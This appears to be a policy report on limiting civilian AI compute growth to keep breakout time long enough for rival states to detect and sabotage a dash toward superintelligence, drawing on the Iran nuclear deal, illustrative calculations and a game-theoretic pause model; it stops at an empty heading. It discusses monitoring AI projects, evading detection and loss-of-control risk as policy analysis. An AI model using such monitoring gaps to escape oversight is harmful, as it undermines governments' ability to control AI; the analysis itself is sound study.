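# Limiting the growth of civilian AI computing power to preserve warning time between rival states

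## What is breakout time, and why does deterrence depend on it?

Breakout time is the time a state would need to reach a forbidden capability once it decides to misuse equipment that other states let it keep for peaceful purposes. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the equipment is centrifuges and the capability is enough uranium for one bomb. Writers on AI policy also apply it to computing power, or compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to build AI systems and run them for customers. A state with many such chips in commercial use could suddenly divert them to an attempt to build strategically decisive AI, and whether its rivals could stop the attempt depends on how long it would take. One possible remedy is a compute cap, a binding limit on the number of chips, their yearly growth, the size of a cluster or the capacity for serving users.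 The cap would be meant to keep any such attempt slow enough for rivals to notice it and act.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The idea presupposes a theory of deterrence set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates for critics the core claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable geopolitical advantage, and that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival.

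A rival has two reasons to fear such a project. If it succeeds, its owner may dominate everyone else, and if its owner loses control of the system, everyone else suffers too. The resulting standoff is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* gives cyberattack as an example of the sabotage and says the threat alone could be enough to deter. It adds that a stable standoff needs clear rules of escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities. MAIM is partly a forecast of what states will do anyway and partly advice on how to make it less dangerous.

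The threat of sabotaging an AI project works as a deterrent only if the sabotage can happen before the project succeeds, because a state that already holds decisive capability may be able to block the sabotage or make its rival afraid to try. Nuclear retaliation, the Cold War parallel, doesn't have this deadline. It deters even though it comes after the attack, because the attacker knows that enough of the victim's weapons will survive to punish it.

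The threat of attack must exclude commercial AI, because if a rival attacked every data centre regardless of its use, no state would gain anything by complying. Both sides also have valuable data centres to lose. But excluding commercial AI leaves each state with a large stock of civilian compute, much of which could be used for the forbidden work.

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer applies to an input to produce an output. Training produces or changes the weights, and inference runs the finished model for users. Engineers measure training runs in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The total for a run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they run. Twice as many chips can therefore finish the same job in about half the time, if fast enough links connect them. A group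 of chips connected closely enough to work on one job is a cluster. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal in computing speed to one Nvidia H100 chip. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines a "covered" cluster as one with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s.

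Training and inference both consist of basic arithmetic operations, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats telling them apart at the chip level as a difficult problem. Chips can often be used for either, though some have links too slow for a large parallel training run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival states, accordingly has a single pool of chips for serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research. Chips assigned to one use are unavailable for the others, and a government in a hurry could reassign all of them.

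### What the Iran deal limited

Negotiators have designed an agreement around breakout time once before. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons need about 90 per cent. One plant can therefore serve both purposes. In 2015 Iran and six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which let Iran continue enriching uranium but limited its ability to build a bomb quickly.

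The negotiators first chose the breakout time they wanted, then worked out the limits needed to achieve it. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), the American team had instructions to extend breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the outline of April 2015, put breakout time at two to three months and listed the limits that would extend it. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all of its oldest type, and use only 5,060 of those to enrich uranium. It would also reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent.

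Rough arithmetic shows why the deal had to limit both centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium. If all centrifuges were alike, the cut from 19,000 to 6,104 would slow enrichment about threefold and stretch a breakout time of two or three months to between six and nine. But only about 10,200 were enriching uranium in July 2015, by the figures in the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*, and cutting those to 5,060 only doubles the time. The rest of the one-year breakout time had to come from removing faster machines and, above all, from shrinking the stock. A state with a large enriched stock has already done most of the centrifuge work before it starts its dash for a bomb. The Washington Institute, a think tank, calculates that a bomb takes 5,000 kilograms of natural uranium but only 1,750 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.9 per cent.

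The United States left the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 inspectors found Iran exceeding its limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Returning to the old limits would no longer have restored the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges.

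Even then, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, would probably have detected a dash to weapons-grade material because it still had regular access to the enrichment plants, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. But governments would have had only days to act before Iran had the material. After that, they would have had only the time Iran needed to build the device, which American officials had estimated at several months to a year.

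Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025, although US intelligence had judged that year that Iran was not building a weapon. We cannot tell from the attacks alone why the two governments acted, but they fit a general worry about short breakout times: a rival that cannot count on stopping a dash once it has begun has reason to strike before one starts.

Nobody outside Iran can now calculate the country's breakout time with confidence. In November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of every bombed site, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, and what happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent remains uncertain, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.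 American intelligence nonetheless estimated the breakout time at nine months to a year in May 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by Israel National News. The estimate had not changed since the strikes of 2025, despite a second bombing campaign, and experts attributed this to the surviving stock of highly enriched uranium.

### Chips as centrifuges, weights as uranium

In AI, chips correspond to centrifuges because their number and speed determine how fast the work goes. Model weights correspond to enriched uranium because they store the results of the computation used in training, so a state that already has a strong commercial model can begin its breakout from that model.

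The analogy with nuclear breakout is good but incomplete. The advocacy institute JINSA (2022) lists four factors that determine Iran's breakout time: the size of its uranium stock, the enrichment level, the number of centrifuges and their efficiency. Enrichment level corresponds to the capability of the most capable AI model allowed, the number of centrifuges to the number of chips, and centrifuge efficiency to the speed of the chips and the quality of the training methods. The size of the stock has no real counterpart. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and 300 kilograms is less useful than 10,000, but a model's weights are a file, and one copy is as useful as a thousand.

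Defense One points out that nuclear negotiators can relax one limit without changing breakout time if they tighten another, for instance by allowing more uranium but fewer centrifuges. By the same logic, a treaty that allows stronger commercial AI models must allow less compute to keep breakout time the same. Chips are easier to limit than models because inspectors can't be sure they have found every copy of a model file.

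Chips, however, are worth far more to their owners than centrifuges were to Iran. Iran could agree to put two thirds of its centrifuges into storage without interrupting any service its citizens used daily. A comparable cut in AI chips would take capacity from paying customers across the economy. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to count and cap AI like a weapon, because AI is a general-purpose capability. That is a reason to expect a cap to be expensive, but it doesn't rule out the use of the same chips for a breakout.

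The finishing line is also much harder to define for AI. Nuclear inspectors use a "significant quantity", which the IAEA glossary defines as the approximate amount of material with which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive can no longer be excluded. For highly enriched uranium, the usual figure is about 25 kilograms. This is a proxy, since it leaves out building the device, but it is a specific number. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observes that *Superintelligence Strategy* never precisely defines its red line. The critique turns instead to an example Hendrycks gave later, of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expected such an effort to take months and to be visible to rivals, a claim that needs separate examination. The example is also awkward because thousands of AIs doing research are largely thousands of models running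 inference, which commercial data centres already do routinely.

Finally, progress in AI speeds up further progress. A better model can help write the code and run the experiments for its successor, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. In Gan's scenario, development runs from a system that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The scenario assumes, for illustration, that this takes 18 months at full speed and that the first half of the distance takes about 15 of them. The last stretch of uranium enrichment is also short, since going from 60 per cent to 90 takes little extra work, but centrifuges run at a steady pace, so anyone who knows the inventory can compute the time left. In AI the pace may change during the breakout, so an estimate based on the speed of past research could be far too long.

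### The condition for deterrence

Five intervals are enough to state what deterrence requires.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Breakout time (*B*) | From the decision to divert tolerated compute until the state reaches the forbidden capability |
| Conversion time (*C*) | The part of *B* spent preparing commercial data centres for the forbidden work, before that work starts |
| Detection time (*D*) | From the start of the breakout until a rival is confident that it is under way |
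| Response time (*R*) | From that finding until a countermeasure takes effect |
| Warning time (*W*) | What remains of the breakout once the rival is confident: *B* − *D* |

The threat of sabotage works only if *W* > *R*, that is, if *B* > *D* + *R*. JINSA warned that an Iranian breakout time below two months could defeat American efforts to detect a dash and respond effectively, which puts *D* + *R* at roughly two months. By that estimate, a one-year breakout time left about ten months to spare, and one of less than a week was too short.

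Nuclear inspectors use some of these terms slightly differently. They define conversion time as the time needed to turn diverted material into the components of a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, on the cautious assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else. AI monitoring should be just as cautious, since a government planning an AI breakout would also prepare what it could in advance. But detection should be faster than the IAEA's rule requires, because if it takes as long as the rest of the breakout, *W* is zero and no response can arrive in time.

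Gan's model has a similar condition, except that the rival responds to a secret advance by resuming its own development rather than by sabotage. Detection and response together must take less time than the cheating state needs to catch up. Monitoring finds proof at random, at an average rate of *m* findings per month, so the chance of at least one finding within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Gan assigns illustrative payoffs of 2.5 to mutual restraint, 3.2 to an unanswered breakout and 1.0 to a renewed race. With these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 per cent. Over twelve months, reaching that chance requires only enough monitoring to find proof once every 31 months on average. If the window is halved to six months with the same monitoring, the chance falls to about 17 per cent and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

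A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating a bad bet, but it leaves a 68 per cent chance that a breakout succeeds. A state that believes its survival is at stake would hardly accept that risk. By the same formula, to hold the chance of success to 5 per cent, monitoring would have to produce proof within four months on average if the window is a year, and within two months if the window is six months.

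## How does growth in civilian computing power shorten breakout time?

A state that breaks out has to prepare its commercial data centres and then carry out the forbidden computation on them. If the forbidden capability comes from one large training run, breakout time is

*B* = *C* + *F* / (*N* × *s* × *u*)

Here *C* is conversion time, *F* is the number of FLOP the run requires, *N* is the number of diverted chips and *s* is the number of FLOP each chip can perform per second. Utilisation, *u*, is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, which is below 1 because they spend part of any run waiting for data. *F* counts only the computation still needed given the state's existing models, and it falls as training methods improve.

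### An illustrative case

Nobody knows how much computation a decisive capability would take, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose the run needs 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about ten times the largest training run of publicly known size, xAI's Grok 4, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The state diverts one million H100-equivalents, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation. Preparing the data centres takes 30 days.

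Together the chips perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second, so the run takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. Including conversion, breakout time is about 175 days. If a rival needs 60 days to detect the breakout and another 60 to respond, the safety margin is about 55 days.

One million H100-equivalents is a much larger share of some states' computing power than of others'. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies China had about two million, so the example would divert half of them. On the American side, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

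The assumed speed is also cautious. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines H100-equivalents by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, on the understanding that major laboratories now widely use that format for training. If the breakout run used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, it would take 72 days instead of 145, and breakout time would fall to 102 days, 18 fewer than detection and response need. The margin in the example therefore depends on the number format, which the rival could not be sure of.

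If the fleet grows and the state can always divert the same share of it, the run gets shorter but conversion still takes 30 days. The margin reaches zero when the fleet has about 1.6 million chips, because the run then takes 90 days. A fleet that doubles every year reaches that size in about eight months, and one that doubles every six months reaches it in about four.

These figures are for a fleet that stays fixed once the run begins. If the fleet were doubling yearly and the state could add new chips as they arrived, the run would take about 128 days instead of 145.

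Breakout time in this example cannot fall below 30 days, however much the fleet grows, because converting the data centres takes that long. Conversion makes up about a sixth of breakout time at the start and about three quarters after two years of doubling every six months, so any control that lengthened conversion would matter more as the fleet grew.

### How fast the stock is growing

The stock of AI chips is growing at a rate between those two. The computing power of all AI chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, a doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's figures as reported in the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Growth at that rate would use up the 55-day margin in about six months.

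| Months from the start | Fleet doubles yearly | Fleet grows 2.6-fold a year | Fleet doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 days | 175 days | 175 days |
| 6 | 132 days | 120 days | 102 days |
| 12 | 102 days | 86 days | 66 days |
| 24 | 66 days | 51 days | 39 days |

The table gives breakout time in the illustrative case. When breakout takes less than 120 days, the rival can no longer stop it, and when it takes less than 60, it is over before the rival is sure it has begun. At the current rate of growth, breakout time in this example falls below 60 days after about 20 months.

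Growth in the stock of AI computing power has slowed but is still fast. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022 and that it tripled in 2025. The computing power that companies buy each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

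These figures are worldwide, but a deterrence regime would have to track particular states. A single owner's computing power can grow much faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which matches the six-month doubling time in the last column. The worldwide figures also count chips on delivery, when some are not yet running in a data centre. They therefore somewhat overstate what a state could divert at once, although the remaining chips will soon be available.

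The rate also depends on the kind of work the breakout requires. If the forbidden project consists of thousands of AI systems doing research, the relevant capacity is the number of systems the chips can run, which has grown faster than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates this capacity with an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works through long tasks. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that this capacity rose 4.6-fold over the same year, with a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1.

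Much of the difference comes from Nvidia's recent chips, which have more and faster memory. On the index, one GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 from the previous generation, but Epoch AI expects a gain of only about 2.2 times from the next generation. The index is theoretical, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. Still, a state that measured its rival's fleet only in FLOP would have underestimated the growth of this capacity over the past year.

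### How a pause loses its warning time

In the illustrative case, the state has to complete a fixed amount of computation. Gan asks how long a state that cheats on a pause would need to catch up with a rival that has stopped. He calls his result a clock because this time gets shorter even while both sides comply.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower's own research depends on its compute, but quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year. The follower also learns from the leader's methods, a process he calls diffusion. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

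If the leader stops, diffusion fades as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. The follower must close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research, which is slow, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant pace *a*, the gap is *G* and the diffusion rate is *δ*, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*. Gan takes both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from scenario work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits the diffusion rate, which nobody has measured directly, to match them.

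If both states pause, their models stay as they are, but their companies keep buying chips to serve customers. A follower that cheats a year into the pause has the same gap to close but twice the research capacity, so it catches up in 8.61 months. After two years, it has four times its original research capacity and needs 5.74 months. Quadrupling research capacity cuts the catch-up time by about half rather than three quarters because extra chips don't speed up diffusion.

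A deadline for discovering cheating that was short enough when the states signed can therefore become too long. Suppose the agreement requires each side to discover cheating within a year. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 could overtake the leader 8.61 months later, so discovering it after ten months would meet the deadline but be too late.

The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring the states need to deter cheating. Neither state will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement.

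| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Average time to a finding needed for deterrence (months) | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0 to each state, so both prefer the agreement as long as the value in the last column stays above 1.0. It falls to 1.0 in month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months, even though the leader's lead is as long as it was on the first day. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for it.

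### How much depends on the assumptions

Month 18.9 depends on illustrative payoffs, which Gan builds from a few assumed values, so it is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. He gives each state a value of 1 for survival and 4 for full strategic control, and the two states share control equally if they cooperate or race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. He subtracts 0.8 for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 before monitoring, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

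How long cooperation can last depends most on how fast compute grows and how much monitoring costs. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation can last only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheating follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts.

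Gan's main case assumes that the leader can restart at once, but a two-month delay brings the date forward to month 10.9. The overall speed of AI development has much less effect. Doubling the assumed time from automated engineering to superhuman science, from 18 months to 36, moves the date only to month 19.1.

The date is also very sensitive to how dangerous the governments think a race would be. The payoffs use a 40 per cent risk, half the 80 per cent that the model produces when both states race. With the model's risks, a leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would prefer to keep waiting, because restarting would be too dangerous. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. A lower estimate of 28 per cent doesn't help, because the agreement then has less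 to offer and ends almost at once, in month 0.1.

Similar rivals have much less time. A follower that learns less from the leader, and makes up for it with more research of its own, starts with a shorter catch-up time, which also shrinks faster as compute grows. When diffusion accounts for 41 per cent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 per cent, it catches up in 7.6 months at the start, and the last supportable date falls to month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main case, and neither state will pay for that much monitoring at the baseline cost.

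Having more compute than the follower can make up for a smaller lead in capability. Without diffusion, if both states have the same compute, an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost can start only if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind. If the follower has half the leader's compute, 7.3 months are enough, and if it has a quarter, 4.9 months are enough. So an equal cap on both states could leave too little time even where a lower cap on the follower would leave enough, though the follower would have an obvious reason to refuse a lower cap.

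If the states have equally capable models, either one gets ahead as soon as it cheats. How long cooperation lasts then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires 12 months of full-speed progress, but it never starts if six months are enough.

Another problem is that the model counts a breakout as successful when a state overtakes a paused rival, even if it has not reached a decisive capability. In Gan's main case, a follower that cheats from the start of the pause passes the leader's frozen position. But if the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, the leader still reaches superhuman science first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is too slow. The catch-up times therefore matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack before the leader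 recovered. The illustrative case is more relevant to deterrence by sabotage, since it measures the time to the forbidden capability itself.

### What a freeze would change

Gan takes the growth of compute as given and does not test a cap. He does give a formula for a follower that relies only on its own research, his equation (28), and it can show what a cap would do:

*T*(*d*) = (1/*γ*) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−*γL*)) × e^(−*γd*) / *κ*]

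*T* is the catch-up time, *d* the number of months since the pause began, *L* the follower's lag and *κ* its research capacity relative to the leader's. The growth rate of research capacity is *γ*, which is ln 2/12 per month when capacity doubles every year. For equal compute (*κ* = 1) and a six-month lag, the formula gives a catch-up time of 4.4 months at the start of the pause, 2.4 months after a year and 1.2 months after two years. Even at the start, catching up takes less than six months because the leader did the same research with fewer chips than the follower has now.

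If both states instead stop adding chips on the day the pause begins, the follower still has to make the progress that the leader made in its last six months, but its research capacity stays constant. It needs (1 − e^(−*γL*))/*γ*, or about 5.1 months, and this time stays the same for as long as the freeze holds and methods do not improve. For the main case, which includes diffusion, the follower's time can be found by solving the model's equation for its progress with no growth in compute. The rows for frozen compute below are this report's own calculations from these equations and do not appear in Gan's paper.

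| Catch-up time in months | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case, compute growing | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Main case, compute frozen | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Equal compute and no diffusion, compute growing | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Equal compute and no diffusion, compute frozen | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

A freeze therefore adds little to breakout time at first but much more later. Between states with equal compute, it adds less than a month at the start and almost four months after two years.

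Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time by only 1.3 months, from 12 to 13.3. He measures this at the start of the pause, before slower growth has had time to add up. By the author's calculation from the same equation, a follower that cheated after two years would need about 9.4 months to catch up under that restriction, compared with 5.7 without it. The 1.3-month figure is therefore a fair measure of a cap's benefit to governments that want more warning immediately, but it understates the benefit to those that want an agreement to last.

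How the extra time affects cooperation depends on how the rivals' compute compares. In the main case, the freeze keeps the follower's catch-up time at 15.1 months, well above the 6.89 months that cooperation requires, so cooperation no longer has a time limit. If the rivals have equal compute, the freeze is not enough, because a catch-up time of 5.1 months is too short at the baseline cost of monitoring. Halving that cost lowers the requirement to 3.45 months, but without the freeze, the catch-up time falls below that after about five months. Rivals with nearly equal compute would need both cheaper monitoring and the freeze for their agreement to last.

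A freeze would also make the agreement less attractive, because each state would give up the commercial use of the chips it didn't buy. In the main case, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, before monitoring costs. If the freeze reduced that gain by more than about 0.24 (roughly a sixth) and left the payoff from cheating unchanged, the monitoring needed to deter the leader would cost more than cooperation was worth, even with the 12-month window Gan assumes for the leader's breakout.

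## How much warning would a rival need to detect a breakout and respond?

The illustrative case allows a rival 60 days to detect a breakout and 60 to respond. Both figures are assumptions, and published research offers little to replace them with. The 120 days have to cover five stages.

| Stage | Part of | Best estimate of its length |
|---|---|---|
| First sign that something has changed | *D* | None found |
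| Confident finding | *D* | None found |
| Political decision | *R* | None found |
| Action | *R* | One or two months, assumed by Gan for restarting a paused AI programme; none found for sabotage |
| Effect | *R* | None found for how quickly sabotage would stop a project |

The closest estimate for detection and response together comes from Iran, where JINSA's warning implied about two months. That estimate concerned a few known plants under regular inspection. Research on AI agreements has focused on detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) classifies the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals, but its analysis stops at detection and does not specify the response.

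### Why a new building is easier to see than a new workload

A rival has good ways to detect large new data centres, because construction is visible long before any chip is running and the finished building needs cooling equipment that can be seen from above. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. An image classifier they cite detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

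Electricity records are less useful because data centres are not the only sites that draw nearly the same power day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. A breakout also becomes harder to detect this way as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6 times each year, so a breakout with the same computing power would need only about 40 per cent as much electricity after two years.

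A breakout on the civilian fleet would produce almost none of these signs. The million chips in the illustrative case would draw roughly 1,000 megawatts, but the rival would probably have already mapped most of the sites. The buildings, cooling and power lines would not change when the chips switched from serving customers to a forbidden run. The rival could learn the size of the fleet from chip deliveries, but not what the chips were doing. It might not even know who was using them, because AI companies rent much of their capacity from cloud providers, sometimes under secret contracts. Epoch AI, which maps data centres from satellite images and public documents, acknowledges that a perfect analysis of a site may leave it "in the dark about who uses it", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

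Customers might be the first to notice a breakout. A state that diverted half of its AI chips would have to take most of that capacity from paying customers, and the slower service or higher prices would be hard to conceal. But this sign gets weaker as the state's stock of chips grows. Diverting one million chips would take half of a stock of two million but only an eighth of a stock of eight million, and a government could more easily pass off the smaller loss as maintenance or a shortage.

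Researchers might also move to a guarded site or stop publishing. Several of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include interviews, protection for whistleblowers or monitoring of where AI researchers work. *Espionage in Our AI Future (2026)*, an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will produce so much noise and disinformation that human sources will become more important. An informant inside the project could cut detection time to days, but no government can count on having one.

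Inspectors inside the data centres would be best placed to detect a breakout, if they were there often enough. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament. Spread evenly, that is one activity per facility about every five months, which is far too seldom to detect a breakout within 60 days. Data centre inspectors would need to leave instruments behind or stay on site, as Soviet inspectors did at an American plant in Utah under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

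They would also need a way to tell a permitted workload from a forbidden one. *Verification for International AI Governance (2025)*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judges that states could verify what happens in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on a proposed agreement between the United States and China, puts suitable monitoring technology one to two years away. Until it exists, how quickly a rival detects a change of workload depends largely on espionage and luck.

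### From a first sign to a confident finding

A warning sign is only useful if it seldom appears when nothing is wrong. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a breakout is under way, and then sees a sign that appears in 90 per cent of breakouts but also in 5 per cent of ordinary periods. The sign raises the chance to only about 15 per cent. A second independent and equally reliable sign raises it to 77 per cent, and a third to 98 per cent.

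If such signs arrived every 20 days, the rival would be confident after 60 days, as in the illustrative case. A government that acted on the first sign would respond 40 days sooner but would be wrong more than five times out of six. The inputs are invented, but in general, the rarer breakouts are, the more evidence a rival needs to distinguish a real one from a false alarm.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a dash for superintelligence. If the United States responded with sabotage, it would start a needless conflict. But a state that failed to detect a rival's breakout could lose its independence, so each government has a reason to act early on poor evidence. Each also knows that the other has the same reason, which adds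 to the pressure to strike first.

According to the essay, better intelligence collection would probably not solve the problem. Chips, data centres and total compute are the easiest things to watch, but a new algorithm may matter as much as additional hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed for much less than its leading American competitors, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts, and it happens in many laboratories at once, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying could also provoke a crisis, since an agent who learns how far a rival has got can often steal its methods too.

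The DeepSeek case shows that a rival can count every chip correctly and still get the breakout time wrong. In the formula for the illustrative case, its estimate of *N* would be right but its estimate of *F* would be too high. A cap on chips would not correct that error, but it would leave a larger margin for it.

### The dispute over red lines

Deterrence also requires both sides to know what would trigger a response. MIRI's critique of MAIM sets out seven conditions:

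1. The state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Its rival can monitor that line.
3. The rival can communicate it clearly.
4. The rival is credibly able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival is credibly willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the state could gain.
7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI considers MAIM's main weakness to be the lack of a clear line that rivals can monitor. Thousands of AIs doing fully automated research would be about the last sign anyone could react to. Before that point, each new model helps researchers a little more than the last, and no single step seems to justify an attack. An earlier line based on capability is hard to draw, because a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training or software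 built around it.

The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections, the state making the threat may be unable to tell when to carry it out.

The critic David Abecassis has argued that an intelligence recursion, the sequence from automated research to superintelligence, could take days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which they say would leave plenty of time. If the recursion did prove too fast, they argue, transparency would let states enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja see poor visibility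 as a danger of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states practise deterrence.

A recursion that takes "months to years" could be shorter or longer than the 120 days assumed for detection and response. One that took three months would be over before the rival could stop it, while one that took a year would leave about eight months to spare. The margin also depends heavily on when the rival becomes confident that a breakout is under way. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the second half of the progress takes only the last three months, so a rival that was sure by the halfway point would have about 90 days for a 60-day response. If it needed another month to be sure, it would have no margin.

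The argument for ambiguity is weaker. A vague line may discourage a cautious government from approaching it, but it also slows detection, because officials who have seen the evidence must still agree on whether it shows a violation. Transparency would help more, but it carries risks. War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, and notes that better AI analysis would catch more violations but also let inspectors infer things they were not supposed to learn. Governments might respond by restricting access.

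MIRI's remedy is to restrict an earlier step that is easier to monitor, such as producing advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. The best argument for a cap on grounds of detection is that a state that exceeds a limit on chips breaks the agreement before it starts the forbidden work, so its rival can do some of the detecting, and perhaps some of the responding, before breakout time begins to run. This advantage disappears if the state stays under the cap until it diverts the chips.

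### From a finding to an effect

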